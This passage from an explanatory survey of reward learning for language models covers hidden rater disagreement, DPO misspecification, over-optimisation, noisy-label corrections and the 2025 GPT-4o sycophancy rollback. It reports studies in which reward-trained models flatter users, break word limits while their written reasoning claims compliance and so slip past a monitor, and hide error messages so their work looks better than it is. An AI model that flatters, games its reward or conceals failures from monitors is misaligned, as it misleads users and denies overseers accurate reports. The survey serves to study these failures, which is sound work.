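This lower limit is 1.08 at β = 1 and about 2.5 at β = 5. Without a penalty for leaving the original chatbot, the distortion of standard RLHF is at least about β when β is large. When training must keep the chatbot near the original, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning, which looks for a chatbot that no permitted rival would beat in a head-to-head vote, comes close to the lower limit in both settings. These are worst cases, and a population with similar tastes would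 lose much less.

### Scores that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should output a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide distribution suggests that something outside the input affects people's judgements. They summarised this for a whole dataset as

r² = variance of the answers' average scores ÷ (that variance + average variance within an answer's distribution)

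They tested the idea on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. With one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method detected the mixture without data on which instructions each rater followed.

They also tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A distributional model did no better when answers were scored by their average (32%). Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution lowered the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%, close to the ordinary model's 68%. A wide distribution, like a low β̂ on the robot arm, is a reason for caution, but it does not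 identify what the model is missing.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that doubling every average and standard deviation in these distributions leaves all the predicted votes unchanged, so comparisons cannot set the scale. To set it, they add two rough labels for each answer, showing whether it passes a low and a high standard of quality. If the standards are set at 0 and 1, and an answer passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time, its bell curve must have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. On four datasets where raters disagreed, the method improved both the reward models and the chatbots trained with them. But the labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, so they may miss disagreements that only people would have.

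A single bell curve also describes the 60–40 example poorly, because it would centre on −1.4, a difference that nobody in either group experiences. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) used distributions that can have several peaks and found that they matched the spread of human ratings better than single scores did. The distributions had several peaks more often where raters disagreed strongly.

*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) observed that even a perfect distribution of scores for each answer does not link the same person's judgements across answers. A reward model might learn that opinions are split on both the Pell Grant and advice about student loans without learning that the same students want both. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) therefore inferred a hidden variable for each rater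 from their choices. In a toy problem with four kinds of rater, this method recovered all four reward functions, while ordinary training averaged them and a distributional model could not separate them.

Results with real raters and larger tasks have been mixed. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) divided 21 raters into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The two models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, against 52.1% for one shared model, so none did much better than chance. Small groups also provide little data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that a leading method with separate group rewards did poorly when the worst-off group was a minority. Learning the traits that groups have in common raised the win rate by up to 20%.

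Developers could instead ask for numerical scores, which record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a least-squares fit to true benefits recovers the average benefit. But people use rating scales differently, and *PEBS* (2026) notes that a single model fitted to everyone's scores then describes an average rater who matches no actual person. *PEBS* instead calibrates each rater separately, which requires a record of who gave each score.

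### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, they train the chatbot itself on the comparisons. The method relies on a property of the penalised objective used in RLHF. If a chatbot could assign any probability to any answer, the best one would make each answer's probability proportional to

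original probability × exp(reward ÷ τ)

Turning this around gives the reward that a chatbot's probabilities imply, apart from a constant for each prompt:

implied reward = τ × ln(new probability ÷ original probability)

DPO puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the chatbot until they fit the raters' choices.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that no real chatbot can assign probabilities so freely. A chatbot has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so a change that affects one answer also affects others. The implied rewards therefore form a restricted set, which usually leaves out the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues proved that DPO picks the member of this set closest to the true reward, measuring closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence and giving more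 weight to pairs that raters compared more often. The result can therefore depend on which pairs the developers collected.

They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that chooses among three answers worth 1, 2 and 0. It has a single parameter θ, and the answers' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, respectively. The chatbot starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely, and can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely.

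Suppose τ = 10 and nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. Raters choose the first answer 73% of the time, and DPO matches this at θ = 0.1. The chatbot now gives the first answer 36.7% of the time and the second, which is the best, only 30.1%. Its average reward falls from 1 to 0.97, even with unlimited data from raters who fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. If nearly all the comparisons had been between the first and second answers, DPO would have reached θ = −0.05 and an average reward of 1.02. RLHF with an accurate reward model would also end up near θ = −0.05, whichever pairs the raters compared.

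Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable amount to each answer's implied reward. It allows only adjustments that would not change the chatbot that RLHF produces. In the example, this means the adjustments must treat the first two answers alike, and the true rewards then split into two parts:

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

The value θ = −0.05 implies exactly the first part, and the adjustment absorbs the second. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on exam questions from many subjects. Its accuracy was 25.4% before this training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

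A larger model helps with this kind of misspecification because more parameters can widen the set of implied rewards. But neither a larger model nor AuxDPO helps with hidden context. AuxDPO assumes that all the comparisons reflect one true reward, so with the 60–40 votes its target would be the same lead of 0.41 for A. The theory behind AuxDPO also holds only while the chatbot stays close to the original.

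### Errors that appear under optimisation

A reward model can fit its training data well and still fail once a chatbot is trained to optimise the reward model's score, a problem researchers call over-optimisation. Suppose people's true score for an answer rises by 1 for every 100 words up to 300 words, then falls by 1 for every further 100. The original chatbot writes between 100 and 300 words, and a reward model that can represent only straight lines fits the scores of those answers perfectly. Training then pushes the chatbot towards longer answers. At 600 words the reward model gives a score of 6, but the true score is 0.

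Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute the problem to misspecification combined with changing data. They assume that the human reward generally lies outside the set of functions the reward model can represent. The best approximation then depends on which answers it has to fit, so a reward model fitted to the original chatbot's answers is usually no longer the best one after the first update, even with unlimited labels. If the set contained the human reward, it would fit best everywhere. A bigger network could bend the straight line in the example, but answers of 100 to 300 words give no information about where it should bend.

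Their remedy retrains the reward model on the old comparisons as the chatbot changes, giving each pair of answers the weight

(new probability of A × new probability of B) ÷ (old probability of A × old probability of B)

Comparisons that resemble what the chatbot now writes therefore get more weight. In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, summaries from the corrected method beat reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard RLHF. A larger reward model, rather than people, judged the summaries. In a chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 to 4 points.

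The reweighting may explain little of this improvement. To keep the weights stable, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times more likely counted at most about 1.4% more. They also changed the penalty to keep the chatbot close to its most recent version instead of the original. In a separate run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The theory explains why a reward model goes out of date, but the experiments only modestly support this way of correcting it.

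Gaikwad (2025), in the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers feedback that is systematically biased on some fraction of inputs. There are two possible worlds, with opposite rewards on those inputs, and the learner must work out which it is in. After n comparisons, the paper concludes, any learner's expected loss in the worse world is at least

(what is at stake ÷ 4) × exp(−n × fraction of biased inputs × κ)

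The number κ depends on the strength of the bias. If 1% of inputs are biased and their labels split 60–40, κ is about 0.08. The bound is then 11% of what is at stake after 1,000 comparisons and less than 0.01% after 10,000. Because the bound shrinks to zero as data accumulates, it describes slow learning and doesn't support the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". The paper treats labels on all other inputs as coin flips, which is far from how real raters behave, and it outlines experiments without reporting results.

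A deeper problem with the set-up is that the learner could not distinguish its two worlds with any number of labels. On the biased inputs, raters favour the better answer 60% of the time in one world and 40% of the time in the other. But the better answer also differs between the worlds, so with two answers to choose from, raters pick the same one 60% of the time in both. Gaikwad's proposed solution, flagging the biased inputs and taking a majority vote there, would fail for the same reason. The learner would need to know which way the raters were biased, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner cannot infer that kind of assumption about people from behaviour.

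### Reading the model's reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hope to catch a wrong reward by having a second model monitor that text. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested whether this works by giving three models tasks with deliberately wrong rewards. One reward favoured answers that exceeded a stated word limit, another favoured responses written by Gemini over equally good ones by Claude, and the third favoured code that passed some tests but failed others. Control models received the correct rewards.

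By the end of training, the models with wrong rewards showed the unwanted behaviour in 87% of their outputs, compared with 5% for the controls. The monitor flagged only 18% of those outputs. In the word-limit task, models could write three times the permitted length while their reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained clues to the behaviour, which it rarely did in the task that favoured Gemini. Removing the word limit from the prompt, so that the reward no longer contradicted the instructions, did not generally make the problem easier to detect.

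Yan and Hewitt then had a language model compare high-scoring and low-scoring outputs and describe what the reward seemed to favour. One description read, "The reward function favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality." They trained new models to write reasoning that reflected these descriptions, and the monitor's detection rate rose to 85%. The monitor also raised more false alarms, especially in the judging task, where it flagged correctly trained models for aiming at a tie regardless of quality.

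The experiments show that reasoning about the right goal is weak evidence that training rewarded that goal. The descriptions may still be useful, because a developer who reads one can object to it, much as a robot's owner could reject a feature the robot had learned. The researchers made the rewards wrong on purpose, so the experiments do not show how often real rewards go wrong in this way.

### Penalties, fresh data and ensembles

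One defence against a wrong reward model is the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, which limits how much an error can change the chatbot. Suppose the original chatbot gives answers A and B equally often in the 60–40 example. With τ = 0.1, the reward model's lead of 0.41 for A makes the trained chatbot give A about 98% of the time. With τ = 1, it gives A about 60% of the time. A stronger penalty makes the mistake smaller, but training still moves the chatbot towards A, just as a discounted correction still moves the robot's weights in the wrong direction. The stronger penalty also limits how much the chatbot can learn where the reward model is right. Ackermann and colleagues found that tuning the strength of the penalty improved standard RLHF, but not to the level of their full method.

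In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) argues that optimising a model for one fixed reward can amplify errors in that reward. Where objectives are likely to change, Gans prefers to train systems to predict accurately and apply preferences afterwards. This leaves the choice of objective open, but users must then turn predictions into good decisions themselves, which some will find too demanding.

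Fresh comparisons more directly address the lack of data on what the chatbot now writes. Raters would vote against the 600-word answers in the earlier example if they saw them, and those votes could correct the reward model's scores. However, developers would have to pay for new labels throughout training. More votes of the same kind would not help with hidden context, since the same population would again split 60–40. Developers would have to collect different information, such as who the raters are or how much each answer matters to them.

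An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, so that developers can distrust a high score when the models disagree. Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that ensembles help against over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it. Ensembles are most useful for unfamiliar answers, where models that fitted the same data may extrapolate differently. Disagreement does not reveal the problem when every model lacks the same input. For example, five reward models trained on the 60–40 votes would all put A ahead by about 0.41.

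## Which human ratings should language-model training discount?

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The updated chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days later, and its explanation of the sycophancy centres on how the company used customers' ratings.

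### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chatbots on a weighted mix of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

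Some made-up numbers show how a modest change of weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above, and the thumbs signal has weight w. The flattering answer's overall lead is

2 × w − 1 × (1 − w) = 3w − 1

Training favours the frank answer while w is below a third and the flattering one as soon as w is above it.

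OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the user data. The metrics in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial probably shared the weakness of the new training signal.

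After the release, OpenAI first changed the chatbot's standing instructions and then restored the previous version. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to try new models on volunteers first. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

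The earlier statement says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The later one is more cautious. It lists changes to memory and data freshness alongside the thumbs signal, and says that each had looked beneficial alone but that they may have contributed to the problem in combination. Neither statement reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed.

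Users who gave a flattering answer a thumbs-up probably did like it, but OpenAI mistakenly treated those ratings as evidence of how they wanted a chatbot to behave over months of use. It also erred by giving less weight to its expert testers, whose feedback conflicted with the users' ratings.

### What a click leaves out

A robot arm can compare the effort of a person's push with the least effort that would have had the same effect, and discount the push if it seems wasteful. This doesn't work for ratings, because clicking thumbs-up takes the same effort whether the rater checked every line of the answer or just liked the compliment in its first sentence. Developers who want to discount some ratings therefore need other evidence, such as other people's ratings, the same person's later ratings, or what they know about the rater's situation.

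Asking people the same question twice is a simple way to check their ratings. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them repeated the task after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 73.9% of the comparisons they had first rated "much better" and 58.6% of those they had first rated "slightly better".

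These figures give a rough error rate. Suppose each person has a fixed preference and reports the opposite with probability ε, independently each time. The two reports match if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

An agreement of 68% implies ε = 0.2, so one label in five is wrong. The same calculation gives error rates of about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. Some people may have changed their minds, and ten people are a small sample. Still, the scale adds a little information that a click alone lacks, since people are more consistent when they report a strong preference. The researchers used only the strong preferences when they tested reward models.

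### Correcting for random errors

Random errors shrink the differences between a reward model's scores. If 90% of people truly prefer answer A and ε = 0.2, the share of labels favouring A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. Bradley–Terry training then gives A a lead of 1.05 points instead of the correct 2.20. A still ranks first, but halving the differences in a reward signal reduces its influence when developers add it to other signals, as in the example of the flattering answer.

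Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a correction. Training normally minimises a loss ℓ, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the stated label. They replaced it with

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × ℓ(stated label) − ε × ℓ(flipped label)] ÷ (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 × ℓ(stated) − 0.33 × ℓ(flipped). Suppose the true preference is for A and the model gives A a probability of 73%. The ordinary loss is 0.313 for a label that favours A and 1.313 for one that favours B. If one of five labels is flipped, the ordinary loss averages 0.513. The corrected loss is −0.020 for each of the four correct labels and 1.647 for the flipped one. Its average is 0.313, which equals the average ordinary loss for five correct labels.

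The formula gives every label more influence on the model, including the wrong ones, instead of discounting any. It does not need to identify which labels are wrong, but it relies on the right ones being more numerous. It also needs more data, by a factor of roughly 1 ÷ (1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 times as much at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as much at ε = 0.4.

In 2024, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive film reviews. They flipped 40% of the comparisons in the training data. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, while the corrected version scored 0.99, the same as training on clean data. But they had first removed all the close comparisons, which are common in real datasets.

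Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, using two datasets of human comparisons in which they flipped an extra 0%, 20% or 40% of the preferences. GPT-5 judged how often the trained model's answers beat those it gave before this training. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the trained model's answers won 71.4% of the time on average with ordinary DPO and 84.7% with the corrected loss. When the researchers trained separate reward models instead, the correction made almost no difference (75.7% against 75.5%).

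Their own loss did better in both cases, with 85.9% for DPO and 79.4% for reward models. It is

−ln[(e^Δ + a) ÷ (e^Δ + 1)], where a = ε ÷ (1 − ε)

and Δ is the model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other. Apart from a constant, this is the ordinary loss with the possibility of a flip written into the Bradley–Terry formula. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered that version and rejected it, because its average differs from the clean loss, although its best fit is correct if ε is.

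The two losses treat surprising labels in opposite ways. The table shows how strongly a single label affects the score difference at ε = 0.2.

| Model's current view | Ordinary loss | Ray Chowdhury and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label by 4 points | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Disagrees with the label by 4 points | 0.98 | 1.32 | 0.05 |

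Under the loss from Wang and colleagues, a label that contradicts a confident model has hardly any effect on training. This resembles the robot that discounts a push when none of its candidate objectives explains it, and it carries a similar risk. If the model is confident and wrong, training mostly ignores the labels that could correct it.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) describes a method that, after a period of ordinary training, compares each label with the model's current preference, then keeps the label, reverses it, or treats the pair as a tie. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, its answers beat those from ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on average, against 55.5% for the next-best method. PLC-DPO did lose to ordinary DPO on a few benchmarks. Cho and colleagues tested whether the method just confirmed the model's existing preferences and report that its sorting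 of labels stayed stable. Their tests with artificially flipped labels cannot show what happens when the model and most raters share a mistake.

It is less clear whether robust training is worthwhile on ordinary data. *Unbiased Alignment* reported gains even with no added label flips, which makes sense if human datasets already contain many errors. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared ordinary DPO with robust methods on a purpose-built dataset about priorities for health workers. Ordinary DPO beat the robust methods without added noise, and the paper's own method won only as noise increased. A developer who overestimates the number of errors may throw away good information.

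### When the errors have a pattern

The corrections above use a single ε for every comparison. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) argues that the chance of a flipped label varies between examples, and builds this variation into its loss. The re-rating figures support this, since slight preferences seemed to be wrong about twice as often as strong ones.

Errors that all point the same way do more harm than random errors, which partly cancel out. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), researchers flipped labels according to the length of the answers, so that raters seemed to prefer short ones. When they flipped 20% or more, Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. A consistent bias towards short answers looks just like a preference for them. The bias towards agreeable answers in ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data is also consistent, so a correction for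 random flips would probably not have removed it.

The same paper proposes giving less weight to comparisons where a small change to the model would sharply weaken its preference. This method held up better under both kinds of error, but its weights were only loosely related to the errors. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of comparisons were flipped, so about 70% of the most heavily discounted labels had not been flipped.

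*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) estimates a separate reliability for each comparison. In simulations where the researchers flipped labels only on clear-cut comparisons, the method corrected between 27% and 85% of the flips, doing better on clearer comparisons, and almost never reversed a correct label. The paper concludes that no method can undo flips on close calls. When two answers are nearly equal, a label favoring either one is unsurprising.

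A more basic problem is that these formulas cannot distinguish an error from an honest difference of opinion. Take the earlier example in which 60% of people slightly prefer answer A and 40% strongly prefer B, all without error. A developer who assumes an error rate of ε will infer that A's true share of the vote is

(0.6 − ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2, the corrected estimate is that 67% of raters prefer A, and the reward model's lead for A grows from 0.41 to 0.69. At ε = 0.4, the estimate is 100%, so the correction treats every vote for B as a slip. People in this example are better off on average with B, so the correction strengthens the reward model's mistaken preference for A.

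### Raters who disagree with everyone else

Developers can also assign a reliability to each rater instead of each label, often by estimating it from agreement between raters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that every comparison has one true but unobserved answer. Its software estimates these answers from the votes, scores each rater against the estimates, re-estimates the answers with more weight on higher-scoring raters, and repeats.

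This approach works well when the question has a right answer and the raters' mistakes are independent. If nine competent people say a program runs and a tenth says it crashes, the tenth has probably misread it. But the paper recommends it especially for "controversial or subjective topics", where the assumption of one true preference is hardest to defend.

Suppose five people rate 100 pairs of answers. They all agree on 50 pairs. On the other 50, three of them want one thing and two want another, and everyone reports honestly. The first estimate of the truth is the majority view, so the three score 100% and the two score 50%. In the simplest version of the method, a rater with reliability r gets a voting weight of

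ln(r ÷ (1 − r))

At r = 0.5 a rater's weight is zero, because someone who is right half the time appears no more reliable than a coin flip. The two dissenters' ratings then count for nothing on all 100 pairs, and the data seem unanimous. Low-income students who want to hear about the Pell Grant could lose their influence this way, even though they know best what they need.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests scoring raters by how consistent their own answers are. Developers would repeat a question later, reword it, or swap the order of the answers, and give less weight to raters whose choices change. The paper separates variation caused by artefacts such as wording and answer order from variation caused by stable differences in what people want, and developers would discount only the first kind. The two dissenters would keep their full weight because they give the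 same answers every time.

Checking whether a person's ratings are consistent requires asking more questions. It can reveal that the person has no settled preference, but it can't detect when a settled preference is a poor guide to what serves them. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either is perfectly consistent, and so is someone who always enjoys flattery.

Whether disagreement counts as an error also depends on why developers asked for the rating. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who apply the designers' own standards, raters who provide evidence about facts, and raters who have a right to decide because they represent the public. A rater in the first role is wrong if the designers would disagree. In the second role, expertise matters more than agreement. In the third role, discounting raters for being in the minority takes away their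 say in the decision.

In 2022, OpenAI's researchers selected raters partly by agreement, whereas Anthropic's let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* notes, did not filter them by agreement. Anthropic banned only a few raters whose work was very poor. A thumbs-up from a member of the public has no assigned role. The person may be reporting that an answer was accurate, expressing a taste or saying thank you, and the case for discounting the rating depends on which.

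### Raters who see only part of what happened

A careful, honest and consistent rater can still mislead training if they can't see important facts. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model people who rate what they believe happened, based on what they could observe, and a learner that assumes they observed everything.

Suppose an AI agent can install a program in two ways. The open method works 60% of the time and displays an error when it fails. The other method works 50% of the time and hides all error messages. A working program is worth 10 and a failed one 0. The rater sees only the screen. They rate a clean screen 9, because they take it to mean a 90% chance of success, and they rate an error message 0.

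| Method | Average rating | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 | 6 |
| Hides errors | 9 | 5 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because it makes the agent's work look better than it is. They also describe overjustification, in which the agent gives up some value to make its good work more visible, for example by spending time on a long report that nobody needs. They proved that an agent trained under the false assumption can show either fault or both.

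Discounting unreliable raters would not help. All the raters would give a clean screen a 9, so they would agree with one another, and they would do the same next week. The learner needs a better model of what they believed. If it knew that they saw only the screen and expected success 90% of the time, it could read their ratings as two equations:

9 = 0.9 × (value of success) + 0.1 × (value of failure)

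0 = value of failure

The solution is 10 for success and 0 for failure, so the open method is better. But if raters had never seen an error message, the learner would have one equation and two unknowns. More generally, Lang and colleagues found that an accurate model of people's beliefs is sometimes enough to recover what they value, but in other cases several objectives fit all the feedback those people could ever give.

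Developers can avoid some rating errors by showing raters more, such as the program running. This is harder with a chatbot's advice. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on encouragement to leave a job doesn't yet know how leaving would turn out. Weighting long-term satisfaction more heavily, as OpenAI has promised to do, would add some of the missing information if the company can find a measure of it that depends less on users' moods than thumbs-up ratings do.

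### Raters who gain by misreporting

The methods so far assume that people try to answer truthfully, but some have reasons not to. Paid raters may want to finish quickly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) reviews ways to monitor them, including hidden questions with known answers, and considers how to pay them in a way that rewards careful work. A rater who wants to steer the chatbot is harder to catch, because they can answer the hidden questions correctly and lie about the rest.

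Suppose five people say how formal a chatbot should be, and their true ideals are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8. If developers use the average, they get 5.6, but the last person can raise it to their ideal of 8 by reporting 20. If developers use the median, they get 5 whether that person reports 8 or 20, so that person gains nothing by exaggerating. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if nobody can benefit from misreporting.

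Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language-model training in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They showed that existing methods, including some designed to represent diverse groups, are not strategy-proof, and that even one dishonest rater can cause arbitrarily large harm to the group. They also proved that any fully strategy-proof method can, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best possible outcome, where k is the number of raters.

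One method estimates each person's reward weights separately, takes the median of each weight, and then chooses a policy cautiously to allow for the remaining uncertainty. It is only approximately strategy-proof, but under certain conditions on the data, the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

A median limits everyone's influence, so developers don't have to work out who is lying, but it also ignores how much people care. The median would still be 5 even if the person who wanted 8 was honest and would find anything below 7 useless. A rating system that lets an honest minority express a strong preference also lets a dishonest rater exaggerate.

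### Lowering rewards that look uncertain

Instead of judging labels or raters, a developer can train on all of them and then distrust the resulting reward wherever it seems uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures uncertainty in two ways, by the disagreement among five separately initialised estimates of an action's value and by the disagreement among three raters. Both are standard deviations. With the settings used in the main experiments, the formula is

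discounted score = estimated value ÷ (1 + model disagreement + rater disagreement)

Singha tested discounting in small grid worlds where trap squares gave a tempting reward but did harm by the true objective. In the smallest grid, an ordinary learner visited the trap 16.2 times per episode by the end of training. A learner that measured rater and model disagreement but did not use them to discount rewards improved only slightly, to 13.5 visits. Discounting by rater disagreement alone reduced visits to 9, by model disagreement alone to 4, and by both to about 0.

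Two details weaken the result. The raters were simulated, and Singha made one of them five times more erratic at the traps than elsewhere, so disagreement marked the traps by design. The discounting learner's average true return was −4.0, which is what a learner would score by using all 40 steps allowed in an episode, losing 0.1 per step, without reaching a trap or the goal. The paper reports that the learner found the goal, but this figure suggests that much of its safety came from inaction.

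Another difficulty in applying the formula to a chatbot is that it divides by uncertainty, so its rankings depend on where zero is. A bad action with a value of −9 and a total disagreement of 2 gets a discounted score of −3, so it ranks above an action with a value of −6 and no disagreement. Singha's guarantees cover only values of zero or more. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, so developers would have to choose one before using the method.

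The central assumption is that a reward is likely to be wrong where models or raters disagree. Singha acknowledges that models can reach "spurious agreement" on a misleading reward and relies on human disagreement to catch such cases. That fails if people are misled in the same direction. Here are two answers to someone's business plan, with invented numbers:

| Answer | Estimated value | Model disagreement | Rater disagreement | Discounted score |
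|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Flattering | 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 6.9 |

Nearly everyone enjoys the flattering answer, while some people value the frank one and others resent it. The models agree about both answers because they learned from the same ratings. Discounting for disagreement among raters puts the flattering answer ahead of the frank one, which had scored higher. It would also lower the scores of answers with information that matters to a minority, such as information about the Pell Grant, because raters are split about it.

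Discounting ratings when sources disagree protects only against errors that the sources don't share. An extra source is most useful if it has different information or judges by a different standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had such a source in its expert testers, who had spent time talking to the new model and knew how the company wanted it to behave.
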